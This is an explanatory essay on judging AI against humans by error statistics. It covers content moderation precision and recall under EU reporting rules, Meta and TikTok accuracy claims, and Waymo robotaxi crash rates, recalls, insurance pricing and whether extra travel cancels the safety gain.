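More than nine in ten of the AI's removals are wrong, compared with one in a hundred of the human reviewers'. This difference is entirely due to the different queues of posts they judge. If the reviewers judged the AI's million posts, they would also make 9,990 wrongful removals.

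The example can also make AI look better than it is. The AI finds exactly twice as many violating posts as the reviewers do because it sees twice as many, even though its judgment is no better. And if a platform lets AI remove only obvious spam and leaves ambiguous jokes and insults to human reviewers, the AI will have higher precision.

A system with the AI's sensitivity would need far better specificity to be usable on unfiltered posts. To reach 90% precision, it could wrongly remove only about 106 of 999,000 harmless posts, or one in about 9,500.

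Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the averages were around 91% and 92%. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples posts it has acted against and has people label them again. Sampling is much better than relying on appeals, because it includes posts whose owners never complained. But the precision figure combines removals by AI and by people, so it can't show which makes fewer mistakes. It also leaves out missed violations, and a platform can raise its precision by removing only the posts it is surest about.

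An average can also hide short failures. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period. One software fault can affect many decisions at once, as in a robotaxi fleet.

### The error rates Europe requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Reporting the accuracy of human reviewers is optional. A platform could therefore comply fully and still publish error rates only for its AI.

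Trujillo and colleagues collected the first figures in the new format, for the second half of 2025. These can be used to work out what share of the tested posts violated policy:

share violating = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The last column of the table gives the result, assuming that each platform's three figures come from the same set of posts.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of test posts that violated policy |
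|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

The platforms seem to have tested their systems on very different mixtures of posts, so ranking them by accuracy makes little sense. Only 1% of YouTube's test posts violated policy, so a system that removed nothing would have been about as accurate as YouTube's, which scored 98.9%. Nearly all of TikTok's test posts were violations, so a system that removed every post would have been about 96% accurate, better than TikTok's 91.8%.

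Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same posts. With a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, accuracy must be at least about 90%, whatever the mix of violating and non-violating posts, but Snapchat reports a lower accuracy. The company may have averaged several classifiers or used different samples. Other platforms may have done the same, and if so, the shares implied by their figures are wrong.

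Low recall doesn't necessarily mean the AI has poor judgment either. Facebook's 52% may mean that automation removes about half of violating posts and leaves many of the others to people. YouTube may have counted only a narrow class of removals, because its 0.15% is very low, especially compared with the 99.96% recall it reported for ads.

Outsiders can't resolve these questions with the EU database. Trujillo and colleagues gathered 630 million records from it, but the records don't identify the posts, so outsiders can't read the posts and judge whether the decisions were right. The entries on automation are also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark any decision in the database as fully automated.

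### What Meta and TikTok claim

Meta (2026) announced in March that its newer AI systems had outperformed its review teams in early tests. In December 2025, it had reported that language models detected celebrity impersonation better than its existing mix of automation and human review. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a summary of an EU report, gives a high accuracy figure but no figure to compare it with.

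| Company and claim | Type of content | Compared with | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: twice as many violations caught, over 60% lower rate of mistakes | Adult sexual solicitation | Review teams | Which posts each side saw, what counted as a mistake, any counts |
| Meta: 5,000 more scam attempts found per day | Scams to steal login details | Existing review teams | False alarms, scams that the AI missed |
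| Meta: better detection | Celebrity impersonation | Current automation and human review | All results |
| TikTok: 99.2% accuracy | 27.8 million removals in the EU | Nobody | How it checked the removals, what it missed |

Meta's sexual solicitation result is the most specific of these, and it covers both missed violations and wrongful removals. If the AI and the human reviewers judged the same posts, the result would be good evidence that AI does better on that policy. But if the AI scanned every post while reviewers saw only a queue, it could catch twice as many violations with no better judgment, as in the example above.

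The 60% also depends on what Meta divided by. Suppose reviewers make 100 removals, 10 of them wrong, and the AI makes twice as many correct removals, 180. If 4% of the AI's removals are wrong, a rate 60% lower than the reviewers' 10%, it makes 7.5 wrongful removals, only 25% fewer than the reviewers. Meta may also have chosen one of its better results, since the average it gave the *Guardian* was 13% fewer mistakes than humans.

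Meta also cites an 80% fall in user reports about the most impersonated celebrities. User reports aren't a count of fake accounts, and celebrities chosen because of an unusually bad period would probably have had fewer reports later anyway. AI may well have caused most of such a large fall, but the figure doesn't show that it did better than human reviewers would have with the same information.

TikTok's 99.2% figure is probably closer to precision than to accuracy, because it describes videos the company removed. In its next report, which used the EU's new definitions, TikTok reported 97.6% precision and 91.8% accuracy. The drop from 99.2% to 91.8% is therefore poor evidence that TikTok's moderation got worse.

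A convincing test would give AI and ordinary reviewers the same posts, including a random sample of unflagged posts. A separate panel would then judge both sets of decisions without knowing who made them. The test should also count posts that reviewers catch and the AI misses, which Meta's claim about 5,000 extra scams leaves out.

### Who decides whether a post breaks the rules?

Whether a joke counts as hateful depends on a written policy and somebody's reading of it. No test can confirm the answer the way a biopsy can show whether a patient had cancer.

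If a reviewer misjudges 10% of posts and that reviewer's labels serve as the right answers, a perfect model will score only 90%, while a model that copies all of the reviewer's mistakes will score 100%. The test therefore can't show that a model is better than the person who labeled the posts. This matters in practice because Meta trains its moderation AI on reviewers' decisions, so the AI may learn their mistakes.

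Having several people label each post reduces labeling errors. When Meta measures precision, it may have two people review a post and ask a third to break a tie. If three reviewers each misjudge 10% of posts independently, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%, and a perfect model will score 97.2%. But if all three misread the same slang, a model that understands it will be marked wrong.

If Meta treats its most experienced reviewers' decisions as the right answers, it could show that its AI matches those decisions more often than ordinary reviewers do. That would help a company decide whether to replace ordinary reviewers, but it couldn't show that the AI is better than the most experienced ones.

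Policies change as well. If a platform relaxes its rules during a test, a removal that was correct before the change can be a mistake after it. A model trained on old decisions may keep applying the old rules, while one given the current policy might adapt faster than thousands of reviewers who need retraining.

### Languages and dialects

In the first half of 2025, Facebook's automation overturn rate was 5.9% for Slovenian, 10.7% for English, 18.5% for German, 23.1% for Italian and 24.7% for Maltese. The AI may work better in some languages than in others, but the rates could also differ if Italian speakers appeal more often than Slovenian speakers. A low rate in a language with few speakers could mean that few people know how to appeal.

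The combined rate of 4.1% is lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages. The language rates cover only ordinary posts on Facebook, while the combined rate covers Facebook and Instagram and may include fake accounts, whose owners probably seldom appeal. Facebook's automation closed about 105 million accounts in the EU in those six months, more than five times the number of posts it removed. Quoting only the 4.1% would give ordinary users too favorable a picture.

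The EU requires figures for each official language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Error rates can also differ between dialects of the same language. The Commission's template encourages platforms to describe how error rates vary between demographic groups, but only "where possible".

Suppose a tenth of harmless posts are in a minority dialect and the rest are in the main dialect. An AI removes 5% of the harmless posts in the minority dialect and 1% of those in the main dialect, so overall it removes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4% of them. If human reviewers remove 2% in both dialects, the AI makes 30% fewer wrongful removals overall but 2.5 times as many for people who write in the minority dialect.

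Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while it previously covered about 80 languages. That could be a large improvement for people whose posts nobody at Meta could read. But the company gives no error rates for the added languages, so these figures don't show how accurately the systems moderate them.

### A missed threat and a deleted joke

Overall precision counts every removal equally, which gives the most weight to whatever a platform removes most. On Facebook in the EU, spam made up 46% of removals, while violence and incitement made up 3%. Suppose a platform correctly judges 99% of its 900 spam removals and 70% of its 100 removals for threats. Its overall precision is 96%, even though 30 of the posts removed as threats weren't threats. If it doubles its spam removals with no change in accuracy for either type, its overall precision rises to about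 97.5%.

Prevalence gives more weight to posts that many people see. That makes sense for a viral video of a killing, but a threat against one person may have only one viewer. If the platform misses the threat, that view counts the same toward prevalence as one view of a mildly indecent photo. Severity weights, like those for crashes, could correct this, but someone would have to decide how many wrongly deleted jokes are as bad as one missed threat.

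Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 183 cases in which platforms had left up content reported for violence or crime, and it disagreed with the platforms in 138 of them (75%). This sample is far too selective to estimate how many threats platforms miss, but it does show that platforms can have high overall accuracy and still make serious mistakes that people notice.

### The case for automation

For most posts, the realistic alternative to AI is no review at all, rather than review by a careful person. People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. Reviewing 100 billion of them at ten seconds each would take about 278 million hours, a quarter's work for more than half a million full-time reviewers. Meta has about 40,000 people working on safety and security of every kind.

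AI is also faster, and speed can matter more than accuracy. Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on EU users' notices of illegal content, which people always review. Suppose 100 harmful posts each get 1,000 views an hour for ten hours. AI that removes 80 of them immediately leaves 200,000 harmful views. Reviewers who remove 95 of them after 9.2 hours leave 924,000. The AI misses four times as many posts but prevents far more harm to viewers. (Legal notices probably take longer than ordinary reviews, so the real gap may be smaller.)

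Automation can also spare reviewers repeated exposure to graphic material. Meta requires its contractors to provide reviewers with psychological support, and it wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of such material. TikTok reduced its EU moderation staff from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in its latest figures, according to Social Media Today (2026), and about 94% of its EU removals in the first half of 2026 were automated.

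When AI replaces some reviewers, fewer people see disturbing posts, but those who remain may each see more of them. Suppose ten reviewers each judge 1,000 posts a day, including 50 disturbing ones. AI then takes over 8,000 of the 10,000 posts, mostly spam, and two reviewers judge the rest, including 300 of the 500 disturbing posts. Human reviewers now see 40% fewer disturbing posts in total, but each remaining reviewer sees 150 a day instead of 50.

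## Does a good record carry over to new places, new software and wider use?

Waymo's ratio of 0.18 comes from 271.3 million miles on surface streets in five metropolitan areas. Using it to predict crashes in a sixth area, or with next year's software, assumes that whatever kept the crash rate low on those miles will hold on the new ones. More driving under the same conditions narrows the interval around the ratio but doesn't test that assumption.

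The 68% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found in their IIHS study applies to the vehicles they studied, and they caution that it may not hold in places where Waymo has yet to deploy or for other companies. Lin and colleagues treat the conditions in which a system was measured as part of the claim, so extending the claim to new conditions requires new evidence.

Some evidence suggests that Waymo's record carries over. Earlier studies had found crash rates 64% lower than human drivers' for Google's self-driving program and 55% lower for Waymo, which Teoh and colleagues take as a sign that the company has maintained its safety while expanding. Atlanta is a better test, because Waymo had no driverless miles there before 2025. By June 2026 its cars had been in about 7 injury crashes there, 87% fewer than the 56 expected, so a prediction of a large reduction based on the earlier cities would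 have been correct.

The size of the reduction is harder to predict. In Waymo's figures, its injury-crash rate varies fairly little between areas, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71. Suppose human drivers in a new city have 2 injury crashes per million miles. If the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate matches the overall figure of 0.18, the reduction will be 82%, but if Waymo's own rate matches its overall figure of 0.67, the reduction will be only 66%. The second forecast looks more realistic, since Phoenix and Los Angeles have benchmarks close to 2 and reductions of 71% and 65%.

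### Another company on the same streets

One company's safety record can be a very poor guide to another's. In Chen and Shladover's data, Cruise's driverless cars crashed more than four times as often per mile in San Francisco as Waymo's did, so a regulator who judged Cruise by Waymo's record would have been far too optimistic.

The two companies' crashes were also of different types. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes and 64 driverless Waymo crashes that might have merited a police report.

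| Share of driverless crashes | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| In San Francisco | 78% | 39% |
| On roads with limits of 25 mph or less | 88% | 48% |
| One vehicle hit another side-on | 29% | 17% |
| Rear-end | 17% | 30% |
| Backing | 12% | 2% |
| Automated car possibly or probably the main contributor | 22% | 16% |

These figures are shares of crashes, not crash rates, and the first two rows mostly reflect where each company drove. Some of the other differences rest on very few crashes (five backing crashes for Cruise and one for Waymo). The table is therefore weak evidence about which software drove better, but it also gives little reason to assume that all driverless cars share one crash rate.

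### Freeways, snow and new cities

Waymo now operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo's published comparison through June 2026 covers five areas, none with appreciable snow, and still excludes freeways. Federal records already include crashes of Waymo cars in Dallas, Houston, Nashville and several other newer cities, but Jang's insurance-pricing analysis excludes those cities and uses only the four with reliable mileage data.

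Freeways matter to any forecast about replacing human driving in general, because they accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. If robotaxis took over all the driving in those areas and cut crashes by 68% on surface streets but made no difference on freeways, total crashes would fall by 0.78 × 68%, or 53%.

Waymo's freeway driving has since had a problem that crash rates would not have revealed. In June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because the software could fail to recognize freeway construction zones and ramp closures, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports. Cars had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix.

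*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a recall notice that lists at least eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, and according to the article, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. However, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates three entries on US Route 101 to 5 November. If these are the same three cars, they entered the lanes before the update and don't show that it failed.

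California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for the closed lanes, and the other was because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

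Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 incidents, so they would not add to a count of injury crashes. The headline comparison would have excluded them anyway because they happened on a freeway. The ban was still reasonable because people work on foot in closed lanes, and using injury counts to estimate the fault's danger precisely would mean waiting for enough of them to be hurt.

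### Twelve citations and no collisions

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a new software release can introduce a fault while the overall crash rate stays low. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

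Waymo put this release into wide use in mid-September and recorded the first known case of the fault on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in how often its cars were passing stopped school buses and found the cause. The company updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

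When Waymo announced the recall, it also said it had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", according to The Robot Report. That figure can be accurate despite the fault, because stopped school buses are a tiny part of city driving and even a serious fault in handling them barely affects an average over all miles. If the fault had injured one child, Waymo's total through June 2026 would have been about 183 injury crashes instead of 182, and its rate would still have rounded to 0.67 per million miles.

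The rate of a fault like this should be measured per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives neither the human rate nor Waymo's. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 in which six vehicles, only one of them a Waymo, passed a stopped bus.

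The sixth was an empty Waymo, which stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, two months after Waymo had finished updating the software. The update may have worked as intended and still not prevented this violation, because a person's mistake led to it. According to The Robot Report, Austin's school district had already complained of five violations after Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem, and had asked the company to stop driving while buses were loading and unloading.

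### What can outsiders see of a software release?

Pooled crash data can't show that the latest software is safe. Waymo instead decides whether to approve each release by testing it against acceptance criteria covering the vehicle, its driving and the company's operations, and uses crash data afterwards to check that this process works. In Waymo's view, good results also build confidence that the same process will produce similar results in new areas.

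That is a sensible argument. A low crash rate over many releases is evidence that the process for approving them works, even if each release was in use too briefly to judge alone. But the process can only be trusted for hazards that its tests cover. For example, the August 2025 release was approved, and within weeks its cars were driving past stopped school buses.

Outsiders can learn from the recall report that Waymo's monitoring caught the first case before any citation, that a Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent fix, and that a separate Safety Board chose to recall the cars. The report doesn't cover the tests the release had passed or why they missed the problem. Waymo also says that an independent audit found its remote assistance program in line with industry best practices, but an audit of a program can't rule out a wrong answer from one assistant.

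Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for each software release from federal crash data alone. In the 648 Waymo crashes that Jang analyzed, from June 2025 to April 2026, operators' reports list only three software versions, and one of them accounts for about 99% of the crashes. These labels are too coarse to separate the release that introduced the school-bus fault from the one that fixed it, although both came out during that period. Outsiders can sort the crashes by date, but calculating a rate also requires the mileage for each release, which they don't have.

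### How insurers handle a city with little data

An insurer has to set a price before the evidence is in. Actuaries have long dealt with this through credibility weighting, a simple form of the partial pooling that Jang uses:

estimate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate

Z = local miles ÷ (local miles + K)

Z is the weight on the city's own record. K is larger when local rates vary a lot by chance, and smaller when cities truly differ from one another. The weights in the paper imply a K of about 56 million miles, so a city's own record would get 2% of the weight after 1 million miles, 15% after 10 million and half after 56 million.

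Take Austin, with 74 reported crashes in an estimated 7.29 million miles, or 10.15 per million. The rate for all four cities is 5.59, and Austin's weight is 0.115:

0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 = 6.1

The method moves Austin's estimate most of the way to the average. That seems too strong an adjustment if Jang's mileage for Austin is right, because chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8.0 to 12.7 for Austin's own rate, which excludes 6.1. But the mileage is doubtful. Jang divided Waymo's total miles among the cities according to their cumulative shares through December 2025, which understates the miles in a city where the fleet was growing fast. Waymo's figures imply that Austin's total roughly doubled in the next six months, from about 11 million miles to 21 million. If the cars drove 12 million miles there in the study period, Austin's own rate was 6.2 and the weighted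 estimate was nearly right.

The method is riskier when the city or company is unlike the others. If an insurer had let Cruise borrow Waymo's record on the same terms, Cruise's own 0.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco would have had a weight of about 1.4%. The insurer would have estimated about 15 crashes per million miles, when Cruise's actual rate was about 60. A better model would allow for differences between companies, but estimating those differences takes data from several companies, and few publish their mileage.

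Jang tries to improve on a plain average by giving more weight to cities that resemble the new one, using a machine-learning model to compare road layouts, pedestrian numbers and past crashes. By this measure, Boston resembles San Francisco, while Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix. Before any local driving, the forecasts are 0.68 reported crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston. These are implausibly low, since the lowest rate in any of the four observed cities is 2.90, probably because the forecasting formula omits the effect of the software version. For the version in almost universal use, that effect multiplies the rate by about six, so including it would raise the forecasts to roughly 4, 6 and 7.

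The paper's interval for Miami is very wide, from 0.045 to 11.3, but it still doesn't account for conditions nobody has measured. None of the four cities that supplied the data gets snow, for example, as Boston and Denver do. Jang also acknowledges that the similarity measure may miss hazards peculiar to automated cars, such as construction zones, where Waymo's cars later had trouble in 2026. Using the measure to predict crashes in a left-out city worked no better than simpler averaging, and Jang's simulations suggest that detecting an advantage would take data from about 12 cities.

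Insurers also need data on claims, not just crashes. Waymo's cars had about 5.6 federally reported crashes per million miles but only about 0.43 liability claims per million miles in the Swiss Re study, so crash rates can't be used directly as claim rates. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the insurers' association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently from human ones.

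### When safer cars cause more crashes in total

A robotaxi reduces crashes only to the extent that it keeps human-driven cars off the road. Let *s* be the number of human-driven miles that disappear for each robotaxi mile. Then

change in crashes = robotaxi miles × human rate × (rate ratio − s)

With a ratio of 0.18, total injury crashes rise only if *s* is below 0.18, so that fewer than 18 in every 100 robotaxi miles replace human driving. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, 100 million robotaxi miles add about 68 injury crashes. If they replace 50 million human miles, they prevent about 189, a net reduction of 121. If they replace only 10 million, they prevent about 38, a net increase of 30.

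Waymo makes the same point differently, writing that it would have to increase overall travel by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. That is correct only if robotaxis drive as many miles as everyone drives today. At the break-even point, 82 of every 100 robotaxi miles are new travel, so the growth in total travel depends on the size of the fleet:

| Robotaxi miles, as a share of all present travel | Growth in total travel at which injury crashes break even |
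|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 100% | 82% |

A small fleet could therefore add to injuries while increasing total travel by less than 1%. Waymo's percentage would be right if it referred to the share of robotaxi miles that are new.

Both calculations assume that the human miles replaced have average risk, that the extra traffic doesn't change how often other drivers crash, and that the ratio of 0.18 holds for the added driving. In Los Angeles, where the ratio is 0.35, at least 35 in 100 robotaxi miles would have to replace human ones. If robotaxis mainly replaced attentive drivers, who crash a third less often than average by Goodall's estimate, the overall threshold would rise from 18 to 27 in 100.

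There is little good data on how much driving robotaxis replace. About half of the crashed Waymos in the IIHS study were empty, but the share of miles driven empty may differ. If that share were also half, and passengers who would otherwise have driven would have covered the same distance in a private car, then 36% of occupied miles would have to replace car travel to break even.

Passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus matter more, because the bus usually runs anyway and their switch takes no vehicle off the road. In the earlier trip example, a robotaxi drives 10 miles, including 3 empty, to replace a 6-mile car journey. If all its passengers would have driven, *s* is 0.6 and crashes fall a lot. If 30% would have driven and the rest would have taken the bus, *s* is 0.18 and the safety benefit disappears. Replacing human ride-hailing trips is more favorable, because those drivers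 also cover empty miles between rides.

Waymo compares its service to ride-hailing and cites studies projecting that shared automated vehicles could greatly reduce total travel. Given Waymo's present crash rate relative to human drivers', a net increase in crashes seems unlikely. But surveys of how passengers would otherwise have traveled, combined with a count of empty miles, would be much better evidence than projections.

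### Deploying early or waiting

RAND, whose modeling Waymo cites, tried several sets of assumptions and found that deploying slightly safer cars early was better than waiting for much safer ones. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose robotaxis could take over driving that now kills 10,000 people a year, and that they would be 10% safer than people for the first ten years and 80% safer after that. Deploying them at once would save 1,000 lives a year, or 10,000 over the decade. Waiting would save nobody in that time, and both policies would give the same result afterwards. If early driving also helps engineers improve the software sooner, the advantage of deploying early grows.

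The conclusion holds only if early deployment doesn't delay the better system. Teoh and colleagues recall that a single crash shut down Uber's program, after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that the same happened to Cruise's after the dragging in San Francisco. If a backlash kept robotaxis off the road for the first two years in which they would have been 80% safer, the delay would cause 16,000 additional deaths, more than the early start had prevented.

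It also depends on the cars being 10% safer, which would take billions of miles to establish from death counts. If they were 10% more dangerous, the same decade would bring 10,000 additional deaths. A robotaxi with a ratio of 0.9 must replace at least 90 human-driven miles for every 100 it drives to avoid adding crashes, and empty trips alone could make that impossible. In the 10-mile trip example, even if every passenger would otherwise have driven, the robotaxi would have to be more than 40% safer per mile to reduce crashes overall.

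Goodall's objection to cars that are only as safe as the average driver also applies to cars that are barely safer, because the people an early system kills may not be the ones who would have died with human drivers. Adding up deaths in a model treats the two groups as interchangeable.

Regulators can decide separately for each kind of driving. California's order took Waymo off the freeways, where there is little data on its crash rate and its cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes, but let it keep driving on the surface streets where its low crash rate was measured.
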